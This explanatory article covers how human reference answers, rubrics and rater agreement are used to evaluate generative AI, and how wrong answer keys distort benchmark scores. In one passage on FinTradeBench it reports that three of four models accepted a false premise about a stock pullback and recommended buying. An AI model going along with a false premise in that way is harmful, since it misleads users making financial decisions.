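# Human reference answers, rubric scoring and rater disagreement in the evaluation of generative AI

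## What human reference answers and rubric scores are

Human evaluation of generative AI measures an AI system's output against standards and judgements that people supply. People write sample answers for comparison, draw up lists of requirements, and judge the system's replies. Developers and researchers use the results to compare systems, check automatic graders, and find out whether a system suits a purpose such as answering health questions.

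A program can check some replies, by comparing the answer to a competition mathematics problem with the one correct number or by running code against tests. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProfBench* that evaluation has often been limited to mathematics, programming and short-answer questions because other replies are hard to check. Their example of a harder case is a request for a restaurant for a Tuesday dinner in New York with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, but a good suggestion must be in New York City, be open on Tuesday night and serve vegan food. For open-ended requests like this one, somebody has to decide what a good reply must contain, and somebody has to judge whether a particular reply contains it.

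### Three forms of human standard

Suppose an adult in Britain asks a chatbot: "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon and I still have a headache. It's 2 pm. Can I take two more?" In evaluation, this prompt, with any files attached to it, is a *task*, and the system's response is an *output*. *Paracetamol for adults*, an advice page from the NHS, Britain's health service, gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and a limit of eight tablets in 24 hours. It also advises against combining paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies. The person should therefore wait until 4 pm.

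Two systems reply. Output A reads: "Not yet. Wait until 4 pm, and don't go over eight tablets in 24 hours." Output B reads: "Give it a couple more hours. Rest and water may help in the meantime. If you're also taking a cold remedy, check the packet, because many of them contain paracetamol too."

One way to judge a model's answers is to compare each with a *reference answer*, an answer that people have written or approved. If the question is whether someone can take two more paracetamol tablets before 4 pm, a pharmacist might write: "No, do not take two more tablets before 4 pm, because doses need at least four hours between them. Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and check that nothing else you are taking contains paracetamol." But a reference answer is only one good answer among many, and its wording may suit a different reader. In 2023, *Large language models encode clinical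 knowledge* used *MedicationQA*, a set of consumer questions about medicines, for testing. One of the questions is how Valium affects the brain. The reference answer comes from the drug's label and lists "anxiolytic, sedative, muscle-relaxant, anticonvulsant and amnestic effects". A reply that Valium calms people and makes them sleepy uses none of these terms, but it may serve a patient better.

Splitting the reference answer into separate facts removes some of the dependence on wording. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, had physicians answer 201 patients' questions and then break the answers into 1,589 statements. The physicians marked 892 of these Must Have, meaning crucial to tell the patient, and the other 697 Nice to Have. Evaluators can then compute how complete an output is:

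comprehensiveness = Must Have statements that the output supports ÷ all Must Have statements

If the pharmacist marks the 4 pm rule and the eight-tablet limit as Must Have, output A scores 2/2. Output B scores 1/2 if "a couple more hours" counts as 4 pm. A separate measure counts the statements of either kind that an output contradicts, which would catch a reply telling the person to go ahead now. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) still applies the distinction to answers on two medical question sets.

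A list of the facts that matter can be used without the reference answer itself, as a *rubric*, which is a set of *criteria*, often weighted, against which people score the outputs for a task. The idea comes from educational measurement, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade. An analytic rubric yields a grade for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of small yes-or-no propositions, so the scorer decides whether something is present, not how good it is. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses atomic rubrics. Each criterion has a statement, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the output met it, according to *OpenAIs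 HealthBench in Action* (2025). Negative points let scorers penalise a harmful sentence that a list of required facts would miss.

In the remaining form, which needs no written standard, a person reads outputs A and B side by side and picks the better one. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 such preferences from clinicians, who typed in their own medical questions and chose between the replies of two randomly selected models, or answered "tie" or "neither". Preferences are quick to give and reflect what readers want, but they combine every quality of an output into one judgment. Only 153 of the votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. One doctor may legitimately prefer output B for its advice about cold remedies and another may prefer output A for its exact time, but the tally doesn't show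 their reasons.

A benchmark can also combine these forms. For *CLINB*, a benchmark of questions about climate change, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) had people edit AI-drafted answers and then collected 8,654 preferences between pairs of candidate answers. A model turned the answers and preferences into a draft rubric for each question, and climate scientists revised it.

### The table behind a score

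A *rater* is a person who judges outputs, and a *rating* is one rater's judgement of one output, either overall or on one criterion. The table below shows invented ratings of the two paracetamol replies on a rubric worth ten points.

| Output | Criterion | Points | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tells the person to wait until 4 pm | 5 | met | met | met | met |
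| A | Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 3 | met | not met | met | met |
| A | Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | 2 | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| B | Tells the person to wait until 4 pm | 5 | met | not met | met | met |
| B | Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 3 | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| B | Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | 2 | met | met | met | met |

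By majority vote of the raters, output A earns 8 points out of 10 and output B earns 7. But if Rater 1 had agreed with Rater 2 about the phrase "a couple more hours", output B would have earned 2.

Each stage of an evaluation deals with a different part of this table. In the writing stage, before there are any outputs to judge, experts set the criteria and their points, or write the reference answer that the criteria are based on. In the scoring stage, raters fill in their cells. Evaluators may include a *known-answer check* at this stage, a hidden item whose correct rating they already know, to see whether a rater is paying attention.

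*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs of ratings of the same thing that are identical. Each row above holds three such pairs, and 14 of the 18 pairs match, or 78%. Raters who guessed would also match sometimes, so researchers usually report *chance-corrected agreement* as well, using coefficients such as kappa and alpha. To explain the mismatches, they estimate *variance components*, each of which is the part of the variation in ratings that comes from one source, such as a strict rater or a vague criterion.

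*Aggregation* turns several ratings of the same thing into one value, as the majority column does. An evaluator can instead send a split row to *adjudication*, in which someone looks at the conflicting ratings or reasons and makes a further judgement. Every extra task adds rows, every extra rater adds a column, and each new cell costs money, so the budget determines the size of the table. A *model grader*, an AI model that does the rater's job, adds one more column, which evaluators have to check against the human ones.

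In the human evaluation in *RARE* (2026), five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts from models trained by two methods. Each student rated 36 pairs, for a total of 180 ratings, or three per pair. The result for each pair was the one that at least two raters chose. A win for the method under study counted as one point, a loss as zero, and a tie or a three-way split as half a point. The final score was the average over the 60 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.71.

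Large tables of ratings are mostly empty. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 ratings by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, where a case is one output paired with one criterion. The median case had two raters. If every physician had rated every case, there would have been about 5.5 million ratings, so the table is only roughly 1% full. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and when a case has only two raters, a split leaves no majority.

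### Reliability, validity and reasonable disagreement

Ratings are *reliable* if other raters, or the same raters on another day, would give the same ratings. They are *valid* if they measure what the evaluator set out to measure. Low reliability limits validity, but reliable ratings can still measure the wrong thing.

For *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 consumer questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen. Two people separately labelled each question YES, NO, or AMBIGUOUS if information was missing or the question called for clinical judgement. They used a shared guide drawn from American product labels and agreed on 222 of the 230 questions, which is very high reliability. For 500 mg Tylenol caplets, however, the guide sets a gap of six hours between two-caplet doses and a limit of six caplets a day, while the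 NHS sets a gap of four hours and a limit of eight tablets. If someone asked about taking a second two-caplet dose five hours after the first, raters using the NHS rule would answer yes and raters using the American label would answer no. Each group could agree unanimously, but that would show only that its raters applied their rule consistently, not that the rule was right for this person.

Evaluators can often raise reliability by measuring less. A YES or NO label is easy to agree on partly because it doesn't record whether the reply was clear or mentioned cold remedies.

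The choice of raters also affects validity. In *CLINB*, a panel of mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers ranked GPT-5's answers last among five sources, while a group of senior climate scientists ranked them second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the panel had grown used to the style of Google's Gemini models after seeing so many Gemini and Gemini-assisted answers while helping to build the dataset. The scientists judged only 72 comparisons, chosen from those where the panel and a model grader had disagreed, so their ranking has wide margins of error.

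Disagreement between raters does not always mean that one of them made a mistake. In the paracetamol table, Rater 2 was wrong to mark output A as lacking the eight-tablet limit, which is there in plain words, and a second look would correct this. But Rater 2's "not met" for output B is defensible. "A couple more hours" after 2 pm is 4 pm, so the criterion looks met, but a strict reader can fairly object that a person in pain might take it to mean 3.30.

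Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate lapses of attention from genuine differences in how raters interpret a task, and add forced choice as a third cause of disagreement. Most rating forms make a rater pick one option even when the rater finds more than one reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues would also let raters give a *response set*, all the ratings that a rater considers reasonable for an output. For example, all three raters might think that "met" and "not met" are both defensible for output B. If they have to choose, and two pick "met" and one picks "not met", the table records a disagreement even though all three hold the same view.

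Extra raters will usually outvote one who makes a careless mistake. But if a criterion contains an ambiguous phrase, they only give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides, and the evaluator still has to rewrite the criterion or report the division.

### From reference translations to expert rubrics

Reference texts became a standard tool in machine translation. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *BLEU* that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. Human evaluation took weeks or months, but developers wanted to test changes daily, so they wrote a program to score translations. It counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with one or more reference translations, and penalises translations that are too short. They acknowledged that a sentence usually has many "perfect" translations. In their test,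 a human translator scored only 0.3468 out of 1 against four references, and 0.2571 against two.

Counting shared words works badly for the headache question. All eight words in "Do take two more tablets before 4 pm" appear in the pharmacist's reference answer, so this dangerous reply gets 8/8 on single words. "Wait a couple of hours, then have another dose" gets 1/9. BLEU also matches longer sequences, and Papineni and colleagues relied on averaging over a whole collection of texts to even out such errors, but a patient reads one reply. Research on summarization avoided the problem by dividing texts into small units of content, and Manes and colleagues cite that work as the model for their medical statements.

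Crowdsourcing made human labels cheap. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, about $26 for 21,690 labels. When the workers rated the emotions in news headlines, it took an average of four of them to match one expert. The workers also exposed an error in an expert answer key: nine out of ten rejected a label that identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

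These results are old, and their numbers do not apply to current systems. Snow's workers chose among a few options or entered a number for a short text, and they produced nearly 1,200 labels an hour for the headlines. For *ProfBench*, specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. They wrote the prompt and about 15 to 60 criteria, then marked three long outputs Yes or No on every criterion and briefly justified each answer.

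Expert-written rubrics of this kind began to spread in 2025. HealthBench covered medicine, PaperBench covered the reproduction of machine-learning research, and *PRBench* (2025) covered law and finance. Developers have begun to use rubric scores as rewards to train models, so a badly chosen criterion can now affect how a system behaves as well as how it ranks.

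## Writing reference answers and checking them

A reference answer can be wrong because its writer misread a source, relied on an outdated one or overlooked a correct alternative. A system that answers correctly is then marked wrong. Benchmark builders try to prevent such errors with a procedure that runs from wording the question to releasing the *answer key*, the full set of reference answers for a benchmark.

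### The procedure

Many questions have no lasting answer, so writers need to reword them before writing a reference answer. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives an example in its writing guidelines. The answer to "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" changes whenever a branch opens or closes, but the answer to "Which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024?" stays the same. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 facts, all correct as of 31 December 2024. Lists go out of date quickly. If each item has a 98% chance of still being right, the chance that a list of five is entirely right is only 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

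The evidence for a reference answer can also be limited by date. For questions about the shares of large American companies, *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) allows only filings and prices from before the question's cut-off, since hindsight would produce an answer that no analyst could have reached at the time. The writer also has to check the question's premise. One of the benchmark's questions is whether NVIDIA's pullback in July 2025 is a buying opportunity. The stock did not pull back that month, but three of the four leading models tested accepted the premise and recommended buying.

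Next, the builder specifies which sources count. The NHS and the American product label give different gaps between doses of paracetamol, so a key for the headache question has to name one of them. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with the 3,465 Arabic questions on classical Islamic scholarship in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, because recognised scholars in that field give different valid answers to the same question. Where necessary, they state in the question which book, author or school they want the answer to follow. This makes the answer checkable, but it narrows the question to what one source holds. ListQA's writers worked only from Wikipedia tables, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that a system would lose credit for naming a true item missing from the table.

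The writer then records the answer with the passage that supports it. Models now often produce the first draft. In FinTradeBench, several models write candidate answers, and a finance expert who cannot see which model wrote which picks the best and edits it if needed. In Gaben and colleagues' study, a researcher gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a hand-selected passage, discarded unsuitable drafts and edited the rest before professors reviewed them. Drafting this way is cheaper, but an editor may miss a mistake that is fluently worded, and the reference answers may reflect the drafting model's habits.

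A correct answer can usually take several forms. For the headache question, "4 pm", "16:00" and "in two hours" all mean the same thing, and a key has to accept them all. Some questions also have several answers that differ in substance. Gaben and colleagues store up to eight accepted entries for each open question, along with the minimum number a reply must contain. A 1 means any single entry will do, a 2 means the reply needs at least two, and a blank means the reply must give the one complete answer in full. Only 32 of their 772 open questions have a list of alternative answers. They narrowed the other questions until each had only one answer.

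A second person then checks the work, either by answering the question without seeing the first answer or by validating that answer against its source. Answering blind exposes ambiguous questions, because two competent people give different answers, but it takes about as much work as writing the key again. Validation takes less work, but the checker is more likely to be anchored by the first answer. In a pilot study reported in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that second annotators often deferred to the first when their specialisms differed even slightly, which raised agreement but not necessarily accuracy.

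Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had one of 44 writers produce each question and answer, and a second, uninvolved person validate them. Of about 10,000 submissions, 39% passed unchanged, 51% needed correction and 10% were discarded. At least one more reviewer verified each correction. Most flags concerned typing errors or vague wording, and about 10% concerned inaccurate data.

Finally, the builder releases the key under a version number. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version. Gaben and colleagues add checksums, short codes computed from each file, which reveal any later change. Versions also matter because other benchmarks may reuse the key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces some errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks had copied without checking. A correction to the original reaches such copies only if somebody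 notices it.

### Checking without an agreement coefficient

Kappa, the agreement statistic that readers often expect with a dataset, can't be calculated for ListQA. It requires at least two ratings of the same item, but each ListQA writer produced a different question and answer. The answers also have no fixed categories from which to estimate chance agreement. Even if two people answered the same question, their free-text lists would almost never match by chance, so correcting for chance would barely change the agreement score.

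Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report the validation results instead, and they add an audit of the finished dataset. The audit is more informative, because a pass rate of 39% depends on how strict the validators were and describes drafts that people later corrected or discarded. They randomly sampled 481 questions across all topics and both question types and compared each answer with its source table. They found errors in 8, mostly because the question was ambiguous.

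That is an error rate *p* of 8/481, or 1.7%, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, gives the range of true rates compatible with the sample:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *n* is the number of questions audited, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.0206 ± 0.0121) ÷ 1.008, or 0.8% to 3.2%, which is about 75 to 295 faulty questions out of 9,045. A small audit gives an imprecise estimate even when it finds no errors. With no errors in 100 questions, the upper limit is still 3.7%.

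The interval accounts only for sampling error. ListQA's auditors used the same tables as its writers, so both would have missed a mistake in a table.

### Audits that start from suspicious questions

At an error rate of 1.7%, reviewers have to check about 60 randomly chosen questions to find one error. Builders who want to fix errors, not just count them, therefore start with questions where the models' results seem odd.

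Gaben and colleagues ran several models on their questions before release. They flagged a question if the answer did not fit the supplied passage, if two leading models both scored low, or if two model graders gave the same answer very different marks. Experts reviewed the 462 flagged questions and corrected 112, which is 24% of those flagged and 3.2% of the dataset. The audit did not cover the roughly 3,000 unflagged questions, so the 3.2% is not an estimate of the dataset's error rate.

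The experts reworded 82 questions, revised 78 reference answers and changed the marked option in 12 multiple-choice questions, often making more than one change to the same item. They corrected 7.5% of the open questions that came without a passage but only 1.1% of the multiple-choice questions. Part of this gap is an artefact, because graders could disagree only about open answers, but a free-text reference answer also has more places for errors.

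*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, had a similar yield. It flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Of roughly 1,000 flagged questions checked, 23.8% had a wrong key, and in 65.4% the key was right and the models were wrong. Replacing the key with the models' answer whenever a question was flagged would have added far more errors than it removed.

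Even a version of the method that takes little work is useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key, both in an exam with 25 such questions.

Wrong answer keys also accumulate in benchmarks made up of questions that models fail, because a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that are difficult to classify. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, by human labels, none of the accepted answers is correct for about 36% of them.

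Such flags miss any error that the models share with the key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests addressing this problem and anchoring by checking a random sample of unflagged items and adding a second review in which the models' suggestions are not highlighted.

### Keys that are incomplete or too strict

QUEST-LOFT asks 100 questions whose answers are sets of films or books. The questions come from a larger dataset that combines the names of Wikipedia categories to make requests such as "Non-supernatural fantasy films about televised people". Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, noticed that many of their systems' apparent mistakes looked correct. They pooled the answers in the key with every answer their systems proposed, checked each against Wikipedia and other sources, and labelled it match, no match or debatable.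 They then removed the debatable answers from both the key and the outputs, so that including one did not affect a system's score.

After the revision, 12 of the 100 questions had no clearly correct answer left. All three films listed for "2004 romantic drama films about media" were debatable, and all three listed for a question about Soviet crime films not made in Russia were wrong.

Scales and colleagues suggest that a third or more of the errors in the original experiments came from wrong or debatable answer keys. That estimate may be slightly high. A simple retrieval system had found every listed answer for 35% of the questions under the old key, and their version of it did so for 55% under the new one, so failures fell by about 31%. They had also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page, which made the task easier. Because they pooled answers from their own systems, the new key probably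 still lacks any correct film that neither the old key nor those systems named.

Expert-written science questions have the same problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a system that uses it gets no credit. The 99 questions were all text-only with short exact answers, so the 16% error rate cannot be generalized to the rest of the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies the exam's defects by where they occur. A question may lack the conditions that determine a solution, an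 answer may give only part of what the question asks for, and a worked solution may apply a rule where it does not hold.

A scoring program can also mark a correct reply wrong because it is written differently from the key. Shown a photograph of a jet and asked for the airline, a model replied "Air France", which was marked wrong because the key had "Airfrance". In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected about 37,000 replies that had been marked wrong, from six models on six benchmarks of questions about images. They had a model grader decide whether each reply meant the same as the key, and checked the grader against people on 570 of the replies. When the grader called a reply acceptable, the human majority agreed 97.6% of the time.

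The grader accepted 31.5% of the marked errors. The share varied widely:

| Replies marked wrong | Share the grader accepted |
|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs), by model | 28–48% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs), by model | 21–32% |
| ChartQA, machine-written questions, by model | 0–4% |
| Answers that combine several items, all benchmarks | 39.2% |
| Answers read off the image, all benchmarks | 36.4% |

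On ST-VQA, counting the acceptable replies would raise scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models changed little, with two neighbours swapping places on each of two benchmarks. But the closest pair of models on ST-VQA was 1.4 points apart, a gap that means little when the scoring rule alone lowers both their scores by about 9 points. Because the grader saw the key but not the picture, Ye and colleagues could measure how often keys were too narrow but not how often they were wrong.

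### How well specialists check research reports

Checking an AI agent's research report is much harder than checking one ListQA answer against one table, because a report can contain hundreds of claims and one difficult claim can take hours to check. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether specialists can produce a trustworthy answer key for such reports.

They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each of whom had published in their area as first author. Each student wrote six research questions, had AI research systems produce reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. There were 15 reports in all, which implies only five students. The students judged about 40 sentences per report, with a preference for claims that were central to the argument or that an automatic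 checker had flagged as doubtful. A sentence failed if any part of it was contradicted or unproven.

Of the 621 sentences, 143 were known-answer checks. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence. They swapped the names credited with two findings, changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300, or presented one of several factors as the main cause. This is an easy way to obtain a known answer, because the researcher only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

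Working alone, the specialists got 87 of the 143 checks right (60.8%). They would have got 120 right (84%) by rejecting every sentence. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true sentences they wrongly rejected.

Huang and colleagues then tried a different division of labour, which they call Audit-then-Score:

1. The specialists label every sentence on their own. These labels are the first version of the key.
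2. A model, the *challenger*, checks the same sentences. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
3. A specialist, now the *auditor*, compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and accepts the change only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the key.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

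After the unaided round, Huang and colleagues ran three more rounds of the audit, each with a stronger challenger. The first challenger was a general research agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second and third were the team's own fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden checks rose to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and finally to 90.9% (130 of 143).

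An obvious worry is that the specialists simply gave in to a persuasive model. Huang and colleagues did not tell them how good the challengers were, and warned them that both the models and their own earlier labels contained mistakes. The published percentages for the first audit convert into these counts:

| Specialist alone | Challenger | Specialist after the audit | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
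| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |

A specialist who always deferred to the challenger would have matched its score of 104 out of 143, or 73%. The specialists scored 80%. When they had been right and the challenger wrong, they kept their answers in 19 of 23 cases. So they were weighing the evidence, at least against this challenger. But it was the weakest of the three, and a stronger model may make fewer mistakes but give more convincing arguments for them. The audit also did not help with the 16 checks that both had got wrong.

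There are other reasons for caution about the 90.9%. The specialists reviewed the same sentences in every round, and no comparison group did this without a model, so a second look may account for some of the gain. Five out of six checks involved false statements, so specialists who only became more suspicious would also have scored better. Separate figures for the true and false sentences would help show whether this happened.

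Even so, the audits were a good use of the specialists' time. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test reports, the unaided round used 65.5% of that effort and the three audits together used 34.5%, because the number of sentences needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. In a replay of the data, auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, nearly as good as auditing all of them, while auditing a quarter gave 76.2%.

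An answer key that models help to revise may be biased towards those models. DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 agrees with the finished key on 83.4% of sentences, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, but it had also supplied one round of the challenges used to revise the key. Huang and colleagues plan to let model auditors make most future revisions, and to bring the specialists back whenever those revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

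Huang and colleagues also used DeepFact-Eval to re-examine older fact-checking datasets. Its verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that comes with supporting sentences from paper abstracts. In 12 of the 29, the dataset's sentences did not support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for the system's verdict with the reasons for the dataset's label, without knowing which was which. They could not settle 7, and they preferred the reasons for the system's verdict in 4 of the remaining 10. Huang and colleagues estimate from these results that the system's accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, not 84.6%. They re-examined only the disagreements, so the estimate could only go up, and any label that the system and the dataset both had wrong still counts as correct.

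In ExpertQA, where the labels come without reasons, experts agreed with the system in 28 of 30 sampled disputes, though many of these were hard to settle. The auditors could see how a SciFact label had gone wrong because the dataset stores the evidence.

### What key errors do to scores

Suppose that 4% of the answers in a key are wrong and that no system ever gives one of those wrong answers. Two systems have true accuracies of 99% and 96%, the same on every part of the test. Each can score only on the 96% of questions with a correct key:

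0.96 × 0.99 = 95.0%

0.96 × 0.96 = 92.2%

The systems are still ranked correctly, and the gap between them is almost unchanged, at 2.9 points instead of 3. But on 1,000 questions, the better system is marked wrong about 50 times, and 40 of those are mistakes in the key. A developer who studied these failures to improve the system would spend four fifths of the effort on answers that were already right. No system can score above 96% by answering correctly, so a perfect one would appear to get 4% of the questions wrong.

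These errors matter less when scores are low. The best system without extended reasoning scores below 37% on ListQA, so an error rate of 1.7% can explain very little of the gap between its score and 100%.

The example breaks down if systems reproduce wrong keys, which they can do by having seen the key in training or by making the same mistake as its writer. In general:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × r

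where *e* is the share of wrong keys, *a* is the system's accuracy on questions with a correct key, and *r* is how often it gives the wrong answer that a faulty key expects. With *r* at zero, the formula gives the figures above. If the weaker system had memorised every wrong key, it would score 92.2 + 4 = 96.2% and beat the better one. It would overtake at any *r* above 72%.

RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents that systems sort by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet one published result reaches 98.8% accuracy. A system with that score disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, the system must reproduce the wrong label on at least 9.3% of pages, or nearly nine tenths of the errors. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages,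 which makes the wrong labels easy to learn.

Wrong answers in a key can therefore help reveal models that have learned the key itself. Land fitted a statistical model to the results of many reward models (models that score answers during training) to detect wrong labels in benchmarks. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, against 38% for its peers, which suggests that it had been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a related test, which corrects the key and scores the systems again on the changed items. A system that has memorised the old key will do worse on them.

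### References for systems that match their writers

A key is most useful when its writers know more than the systems do, because a disagreement then almost certainly means that the system is wrong. That inference becomes less reliable as systems improve. In the example above, the key is at fault in 51% of the answers marked wrong for the 96% system and 81% for the 99% system. The real audits found the key at fault in only about a quarter of flagged questions, but the models involved are already being replaced.

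How much this matters depends on what the reference answer is based on. ListQA's answers come from tables, and the NHS sets its own dosing rule. A system may know more pharmacology than the person who copied that rule into the answer key, but the copy is still correct. The specialists in DeepFact had no such source. They based their labels on their own reading of a scattered literature, so better readers could overturn the labels. For questions of that kind, the evidence stored with an answer is more useful than the name of the expert who wrote it, because an auditor can compare that evidence with a challenger's even if the auditor couldn't have found either.

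Auditing is also limited because somebody still has to recognise the stronger case. Huang and colleagues' experts gave up on 7 of the 17 SciFact disputes they judged blind. The honest course in such cases is to leave debatable answers out of the score, as Scales and colleagues did, though this removes some of the hardest questions from the test.

Open-ended work raises a different problem, because a system can write a better answer than the reference. A system that answers the headache question more clearly than the pharmacist did will still lose marks wherever it departs from the pharmacist's reply, so closeness to the reference no longer measures quality. Evaluators can instead ask people whether the system's work or the professional's is better, as OpenAI's GDPval does, or they can list what any good reply must contain.

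## Writing rubric criteria and setting their weights

A pharmacist writing a rubric for the headache question has to decide what makes a reply good, then turn those decisions into criteria that a stranger can apply to replies the pharmacist has never seen. Writing the criteria is harder than it looks, because a statement that seems clear to its writer can leave a rater unsure what to mark.

### From a task to a list of criteria

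The writer starts by listing what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid. For the headache question, the writer takes the 4 pm rule, the eight-tablet limit and the warning about other medicines from the NHS page as required content. To decide what the answer must avoid, the writer imagines bad advice. A system might suggest ibuprofen in the meantime, which suits many people but is dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, so the answer shouldn't suggest it without a warning.

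Some requirements follow from the situation even though the prompt doesn't mention them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Anyone can copy the explicit requirements from a prompt, so an expert is most useful for identifying the unstated ones.

The relevant expertise doesn't have to be professional. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants helped to write rubrics for AI images of objects from their own lives, such as a guide cane, which is used to detect obstacles. The task was to turn the vague idea of a "culturally appropriate"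 image into things a rater can look for.

Next, the writer splits the requirements into statements that a rater can judge separately. "Gives the correct time and the daily limit" combines two requirements, and a reply with only the time neither meets it nor clearly fails it. Each statement must also have only one reasonable reading. If a rubric for the guide-cane image says that the cane must be "the right length", one rater might check whether it is shorter than a long cane, which is a different aid, and another might check whether it fits the holder's height. Both would be following the rubric, but they could mark the same image differently.

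Then the writer removes overlap between criteria. Any reply that meets "tells the person to wait until 4 pm" also meets "says that it is too soon for another dose". A writer may keep both to give partial credit to a reply that says "not yet" without giving a time, but the two weights should then add up to what the whole point is worth.

After setting the weights, the writer tries the rubric on real outputs. Three raters split over whether "a couple more hours" counts as waiting until 4 pm, a question few writers would think of before seeing such a reply. The writer can settle it by adding either "an approximate time counts" or "the reply must give a clock time or an exact number of hours".

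Testing a rubric on outputs risks tailoring it to the systems that produced them. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people write criteria from the instruction alone, then tested the rubrics on replies that the writers had not used. The CLINB rubrics, by contrast, started from existing answers. Starting from answers makes it easier to catch mistakes that nobody would predict, but the rubric may fit new systems less well.

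### How specialists wrote the ProfBench rubrics

Wang and colleagues describe in unusual detail how 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks and 2,449 criteria for ProfBench without help from language models. Each task took the specialist responsible 10 to 20 hours, including the time to justify every criterion and rate its importance as additional, minor, major or critical.

A reviewer from the same field had to approve each stage before the next one began. In one physics task, about an atom with five energy levels, the process went as follows:

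1. The specialist submitted a prompt.
2. The reviewer asked for major changes, such as saying in what form the answer should be.
3. The specialist revised the prompt, and the reviewer approved it.
4. The specialist submitted the criteria.
5. The reviewer pointed out that several criteria relied on symbols or results from earlier ones. A rater sees one criterion at a time, so each had to include everything needed to judge it.
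6. The specialist rewrote the criteria, and the reviewer approved them.
7. The specialist marked three outputs against the criteria, and the reviewer checked the marks.

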